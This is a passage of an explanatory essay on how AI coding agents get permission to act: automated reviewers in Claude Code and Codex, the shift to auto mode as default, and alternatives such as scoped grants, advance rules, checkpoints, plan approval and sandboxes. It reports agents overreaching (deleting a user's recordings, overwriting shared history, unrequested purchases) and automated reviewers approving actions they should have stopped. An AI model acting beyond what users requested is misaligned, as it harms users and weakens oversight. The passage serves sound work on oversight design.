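All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the harm from 0 to 10, and "serious" meant 7 or more, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested.

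These percentages depend on how many harmless or mildly harmful sessions the safety systems flagged. As a made-up example, suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, with serious unrequested harm in ten of each. If the systems flagged all ten in each mode, plus 149 other sessions in manual mode and 407 in auto mode, the rates would be 6.3% for manual and 2.4% for auto, even though the two modes were equally safe. The bias could also favor manual mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it examined in each mode or what share of all sessions they were.

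The grading may also favour auto mode. The reviewer's typical mistake is to treat a vague remark as permission. If the grading model makes the same mistake, it will record the resulting harm as something the user requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. A sample graded by people would help settle this, but Anthropic doesn't report one.

Users also chose their own mode, although Pro users couldn't choose auto mode for part of the period. It reached their plan only in the week of May 18, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026). The two groups may therefore have differed in more than their permission mode. The comparison is consistent with the tester experiment, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

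### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's Codex uses a reviewer at a different point, when the agent needs approval to act outside its sandbox. In the ordinary mode, the agent can edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands without approval, but can't reach the network. With Auto-review, released in April 2026, a separate agent answers approval requests instead of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates automated review with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but went to the reviewer instead, which approved 713 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

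The reviewer caught 90.3% of the overreach in a set of artificial cases. This figure can't be compared with auto mode's results because the cases were different. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave the sandbox, a higher rate than Claude Code's users. As with people, a high approval rate is weak evidence of how much overreach the reviewer catches.

OpenAI calls Auto-review "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't enlarge the sandbox. The sandbox limits how far an unreviewed action can reach, but not what it can do inside. If the developer had been using Codex with her project folder open for editing, the script could have deleted her recordings without any review. Claude Code's auto mode would have sent the same script to its reviewer.

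Trębacz and colleagues also found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had stored a rule allowing every command that begins with `python`. They say Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that during testing it sometimes approved commands it should have stopped. In May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026).

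### From an option to the default

Auto mode also began as an option that customers had to turn on. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a research preview for Team customers. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. The company made auto mode generally available on July 10 and announced four weeks later that it would become the default.

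The change took effect on August 14 for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. Business customers on the Enterprise plan and people using Claude through cloud providers kept Manual mode at first so that administrators could review the change. In *Claude code 新手篇 8.5： Auto mode*, a Chinese-language beginners' guide, timwei (2026) writes that an update on September 25 extended the change to all plans.

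By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and for the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. Some sessions still start in Manual mode, for example when an administrator has turned auto mode off, the model doesn't support it, or the user has kept Manual as their default. Sessions also start in Manual mode at organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, unless someone chooses otherwise.

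On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would change the default in most of its other apps starting the following week. Its *Release notes* have no entry for this change between then and November 30, so it's unclear whether it reached everyone on schedule. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their organizations' default.

### What a user agrees to when the default changes

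Anthropic started new sessions in auto mode for users who had never set a default, and showed them a notice. In a terminal, the notice appears once, at the top of the first such session, with a link to the documentation. Users on the Pro, Max and Team plans who had set another default could get a one-time question about switching, and they kept their setting if they declined.

In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that he had chosen auto mode himself in June, knowing what it did and accepting responsibility if it went wrong. He points out that a default also covers people who never thought about it, which makes it a different matter from his own preference.

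A user who reads the notice, understands it and carries on has arguably consented to the new arrangement. She can return to Manual mode by pressing Shift+Tab, so objecting is easy, as Simmons requires for tacit consent. But Simmons also requires her to know that the situation calls for her consent, and a notice of a change already made contains no request for it. If she starts typing without reading the notice, her silence is no better evidence of consent than approving a prompt she hasn't read.

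A user who agrees to use an automated reviewer hasn't consented to every action it approves. When the reviewer correctly identifies that her request covers an action, she has already consented by making the request and doesn't need to click. For many routine commands, the request is a better basis for consent than approving a prompt without reading it. But when the reviewer treats "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared history, it authorizes an action she never consented to.

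The safety case for changing the default is still substantial. Manual mode was also a default, which many people had never chosen. If most users approve dangerous commands without noticing, keeping them in Manual mode until they opt out protects them poorly. Someone who reads every prompt carefully may lose protection under the new default, but she is also the most likely to notice the change and reverse it.

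However, auto mode makes the agent's work less visible. A user no longer sees most actions before they run, and when the reviewer blocks one, the reason given is usually just the name of the rule it matched. timwei describes a night when auto mode stopped the agent from searching for stored passwords and labeled the block "Credential Exploration". timwei had been using auto mode every day but realized only then that it was hard to say what the mode blocked.

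A user can print the reviewer's full list of rules with one command, and the screen shows which mode is on. This is more open than the hidden review that Michael and Roesner found in the Claude chatbot. But Anthropic can change the reviewer without asking the user again. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so a user who accepted the first model has had the new one judge her agent's actions.

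Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions. A user who asks it to clean up "old branches" may therefore not get a chance to say which branches she meant or see a permission prompt before the agent deletes them. Ji and colleagues found that the reviewer performed worst on ambiguous requests like this.

Anthropic could have asked everyone the one-time question it asked people with a different default. A single question at the start of a session about who should review the agent's actions would have been more likely to get a considered answer than the sixtieth prompt of an afternoon. Some people would still have clicked through the question, and others would have stayed in Manual mode and kept approving prompts unread.

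## Scoped grants, rules set in advance and better-timed prompts

An automated reviewer makes most permission decisions for the user. Other designs leave the decisions to her but change what she approves, when, or how often. Coding agents already offer some of these designs, such as plans and sandboxes, while others exist only as research prototypes.

### A grant with four limits

ConLeash, the program that Li and colleagues presented in May 2026, checks an agent's calls to MCP tools before they run. It describes each call in four ways:

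- Input location: where the data comes from, such as one file, its folder or anywhere on the computer.
- Destination: where the data goes, such as the agent's own working memory, the local network or the internet.
- Sensitivity: whether the data is sensitive or comes from something sensitive.
- Effects: whether the call reads, writes, deletes or runs code.

If the user chooses "always allow", ConLeash stores a boundary made of these four descriptions. It offers her several boundaries, from narrow to broad, and she picks one. A later call runs without a prompt only if it is no broader than the boundary in any of the four respects. With ⊑ meaning "is no broader than", the test is

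call ⊑ boundary if and only if *i* ⊑ *i*′, *d* ⊑ *d*′, *s* ⊑ *s*′ and *e* ⊑ *e*′

where *i*, *d*, *s* and *e* are the call's input location, destination, sensitivity and effects, and the primed letters are the boundary's.

In the earlier example of the agent answering a customer's question, suppose the user allows searches only in the folder `/project/sales/`. The agent later searches that folder again, and then searches `/home/`.

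| | Approved boundary | Second search of `/project/sales/` | Search of `/home/` |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Input location | This folder | This folder | Anywhere on the computer |
| Destination | Agent's memory | Agent's memory | Agent's memory |
| Sensitivity | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | Not sensitive |
| Effects | Read | Read | Read |
| Result | | Runs | Prompts the user |

The search of `/home/` fails on input location alone, which is enough to trigger a prompt.

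Users can also write bans in their own words, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients". ConLeash turns each ban into a rule that no approval can override. It tracks sensitive data between steps, so the ban still applies if the agent compresses a file before emailing it.

This would have helped the developer only if ConLeash had labelled her script correctly. Suppose she had allowed the agent to run code in her project folder but hadn't approved deletion. ConLeash would have prompted her about the script that deleted her recordings if it had labelled the script as both "runs code" and "deletes". With only the "runs code" label, the script would have run without a prompt. The containment check is exact, but a language model assigns the labels for unfamiliar tools.

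### How ConLeash did in tests

Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 invented sequences of tool calls, totaling 3,538 steps. At each step, ConLeash had to allow the call, block it or prompt the user, and it made the right choice 98.2% of the time. It let 98.3% of harmless calls run and caught 99.4% of those that crossed a boundary or broke a ban. But mistakes add up over a sequence, and when the agent used tools from several servers, ConLeash got every step right in only 82.6% of sequences.

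A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers worked out the correct answers by simulating ConLeash's own decision procedure. The benchmark therefore measures how reliably the program applies its boundaries, but not whether those boundaries match what users want. Labelling a call took 4.69 seconds on average, and Li and colleagues expect to reduce this by preparing and storing labels in advance.

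They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers. Of the 1,435 tool calls, 291 crossed a boundary by ConLeash's definition, and ConLeash caught 278 of them. Claude Code's auto mode caught six, but it checks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user has approved. Many of the crossings may have been harmless. If each had produced a prompt, the developers would have seen about six per session.

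In a 16-person study, participants chose "always allow" for 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts. The higher rate could be good for security because each ConLeash grant had a boundary. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, which correctly enforced 45 of the 48 bans participants wrote. The three failures came from vague wording, such as "don't touch my photos". The developer might have written a similar ban for her recordings.

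The participants probably took more care than usual. Thirteen of them said they normally use "always allow" just to dismiss prompts, yet in the study they seldom chose it for ordinary prompts. A researcher was also on a video call with them throughout.

The most important missing figure is how often participants refused a call that crossed a boundary. Unless the user has written a rule banning the call, ConLeash only prompts her, and she can still approve it. If ConLeash prompted for 99.4% of crossings and users refused 13.6% of those prompts, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 13.5% of crossings would be stopped.

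### Rules written before the agent starts

In an August 2026 experiment, Yan measured what people do when a rule sends the decision back to them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same day, which included sorting email, getting to the airport and planning a trip.

The assistant proposed 18 actions. The user's requests called for 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying travel insurance, reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

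Yan compared three designs. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions it judged to fit the request and prompted the user about the other ten, including all the overreach. The third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

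| | Approve every action | Automated review | Rules in advance |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

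Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow", so the rules settled little in advance. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at a prompt and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

Setting rules saved about seven prompts per person, but five of those were for actions outside the four categories, which ran regardless of the rules people chose. The time saved compared with approving every action was too small to be statistically reliable.

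### Why people with rules approved more

Part of the gap between 66.8% and 40.3% comes from which actions people were asked about. Someone who wrote "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about reading her messages, so the people most likely to refuse were missing from the count. But this can't explain the lower share of overreach blocked, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped.

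Approval fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since people with rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything. Overreach made up more of the rules group's prompts, but that doesn't explain why they approved more of it, because its share was even larger in the group with automated review, which approved less of it.

People may have relaxed because they had already set rules and assumed that any request they still saw was reasonable. This explanation would fit the results, but Yan's experiment can't test it. Participants who wrote rules approved 24 of 56 overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details.

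The popularity of "ask" is easier to explain. Spending, sending and deleting each included both useful and unwanted actions, so "allow" would have permitted some unwanted ones and "never" would have blocked some useful ones. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask". They didn't know what the assistant would do later, and "ask" seemed to let them decide when the time came.

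The experiment was a simulation of about 11 minutes, with no real money or data at stake. Assignment was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people solely for the group with rules. Without them, the gap between groups in how much overreach was blocked was 25 points instead of 20, but the group with rules had only 16 people. The designs also differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show that writing rules by itself makes people less careful.

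People also sometimes wanted the overreach. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and even among people reviewing everything, 88% approved it. Excluding that call, people reviewing everything approved 32% of the overreach they saw, compared with 61% for people with rules, so the call doesn't explain the difference.

People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a product team that measured only how users felt would miss the difference in what they blocked.

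Yan suggests showing people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule would produce before they choose it. The software could also propose narrower rules based on repeated approvals, such as always allowing messages to one person. The user would have to confirm each rule, which is safer than treating her approvals as a settled preference, provided she reads the proposal.

### Checking at intermediate points

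Prompting users before every action interrupts them constantly, but if they check only at the end, they may find a mistake that spoiled everything after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for the points in between where a check saves the most time.

They first watched eight people use existing agents. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work. This gives a simple way to estimate what a check is worth:

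expected time = time to check + (chance of no error × time for the rest) + (chance of an error × time to find, fix and redo the work and then finish)

The chance of an error grows with the number of unchecked steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes ten steps without a mistake only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Zhou and colleagues' program compares the possible schedules of checks and picks the one with the shortest expected time. It schedules more checks where the agent is less reliable and fewer where checking is slow.

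In their main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks at the chosen points cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with one check at the end. The saving was about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5% slower. Even so, 81% of participants preferred the extra checks.

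Each check was also quicker because people had fewer steps to review. That should help them stay attentive, but the experiment was too short to show whether they would keep looking after weeks of checks. They also had good reason to look, since six of each person's seven trials contained an error.

These checks can't replace permission prompts for dangerous actions, because they come after the agent has acted. A check after the developer's script ran would have shown her that her recordings were gone. The model also counts only time, so it treats a deleted folder and a wrong item in a shopping basket alike if both take a minute to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting other consequences too, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is.

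### Approving a whole plan

A plan lets the user object before anything happens. It also describes a purpose, which a rule such as `python *` doesn't. A user who approves "delete the temporary files and rename the rest by date" has a better idea of what she is allowing than one who approves only the first command.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, but people can find a bad plan convincing. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. Some could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct its actions as it worked, some could do both and the rest could do neither.

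People mostly trusted the plans, whether sound or flawed. In every group, their trust matched the plan's quality in at least 75% of cases on the three tasks that began with a sound plan, but in at most 27% on the three that began with a flawed one.

Editing helped with one of the flawed plans, in which a single step contained two actions and the assistant carried out only one. Nobody completed that task without editing the plan, and only 10% to 13% did with editing. Editing also made good plans worse. In one task with a perfect plan, the success rate fell from 95% to 75% when people could change the plan but not correct the actions that followed.

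The assistant also made mistakes when its plan was correct. In another task, it often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. About 5% of people got the right result when they couldn't correct its actions, and about 22% when they could. The study used an older language model, so current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but there would still be a gap between an approved plan and the actions that follow.

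Plan approval therefore works best when the user consents to a purpose and a limited set of steps, and the agent asks again if it needs to do something else. For the developer's clean-up, "remove unused files" would have been too vague, but a list of the folders to delete would have given her a chance to notice the recordings.

### Choosing instead of approving

Some prompts are unnecessary because the user can give permission as part of the task. *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt*, guidance from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives the example of uploading a file. The user picks a file in a familiar file window and the website gets only that file, so it doesn't have to ask for access to the user's files.

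The browser can also keep a site from seeing information it doesn't need. A site that can see every font on a computer may be able to recognize the computer's owner, even if the site needs only one font. Chromium suggests that the browser show the list of fonts itself and give the site only the one the user picks.

Letting the user grant access by picking from a list solves much of the attention problem, because she has to look at the list to get what she wants. It also makes the scope clear, since she grants access to the item she picked. An agent could work the same way at the start of a task, for example by having the developer select the folders it may change. She would be less likely to include her recordings if she had to select them.

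Having the developer pick files works less well in the middle of a task, because an agent often discovers what it needs as it goes. If she had to pick every file, she would be doing much of the agent's work.

The Chromium project accepts prompts when people can judge whether they need a feature, when the possible abuse is obvious, and when they can easily see that the feature is in use. A request to turn on the camera meets all three conditions. A request to run a long shell command often meets none, since the user may not know why the agent needs the command, what could go wrong, or what the command is doing once it starts.

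### Sandboxes and undo

Sandboxes and undo can also reduce the number of prompts, because they lower *L*, the loss from a harmful action, in the earlier calculation of whether a prompt is worth reading.

In that example, reading all sixty prompts cost the developer $10 of her time and saved her $4.80 on average, assuming a loss of $1,000 for each harmful action she missed. If a complete backup reduced that loss to $5, the value of a few minutes spent restoring files, reading the prompts would save her only about two cents on average, and showing them would make little sense.

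An agent can still delete files inside its sandbox, so it is safer to give it a copy of the project and let the developer review the changes before they are applied to the original. She then makes one decision instead of sixty, and the review can list a deleted folder first.

Undo can't recall an email, take back a leaked password or, in many cases, cancel a payment. It also works only if the user notices the mistake while she can still reverse it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems make it clearer which actions are reversible, since a user can't easily tell from the command.

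For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. The countdown protects the user only if she is watching. If she has stepped away, her silence isn't consent, so she has to rely mainly on the undo.

These tools are most useful for deciding which prompts to keep. Suppose 57 of the developer's 60 actions were fully reversible and ran without a prompt. If the other three carried all the risk, the chance that any one of them was harmful would rise from one in 10,000 to one in 500. Reading those three prompts would still save her $4.80 on average, but it would take only 30 seconds and cost 50 cents. She would also have more reason to pay attention, because each prompt would concern something she couldn't undo.

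This depends on software recognizing the irreversible actions. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. It doesn't look at what a particular call does, so it can't tell a harmless script from one that deletes a folder.

### Changing or ending a permission

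These designs also differ in how a user can take back what she has allowed.

| Design | What the user has to look at | What she allows | How it ends |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| ConLeash | Calls that cross a boundary | Calls within four limits | She can add a ban; grants have no time limit |
| Rules in advance | The rules, then every "ask" prompt | A broad kind of action | Yan did not test changing rules |
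| Intermediate checks | A few recent steps | The agent carrying on | No lasting grant to withdraw |
| Plan approval | One plan | The steps described | With the task, if the program enforces this |
| Picking an item | The items on offer | Access to the chosen item | She removes access to that item |
| Sandbox with undo | Changes, and actions that leave the sandbox | Work inside the sandbox | She can reverse changes, but access continues until she ends it |

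A user can limit an old grant by adding a ban, without finding the rule that created the grant. A ConLeash user who has forgotten what she allowed last month can write "never delete anything in the recordings folder", and the ban applies even if an earlier grant allowed deletion there.

ConLeash cannot express "allow for today", a gap Li and colleagues acknowledge. Phones have for years offered permissions that expire, and software can apply a time limit more easily than a judgment about sensitivity.
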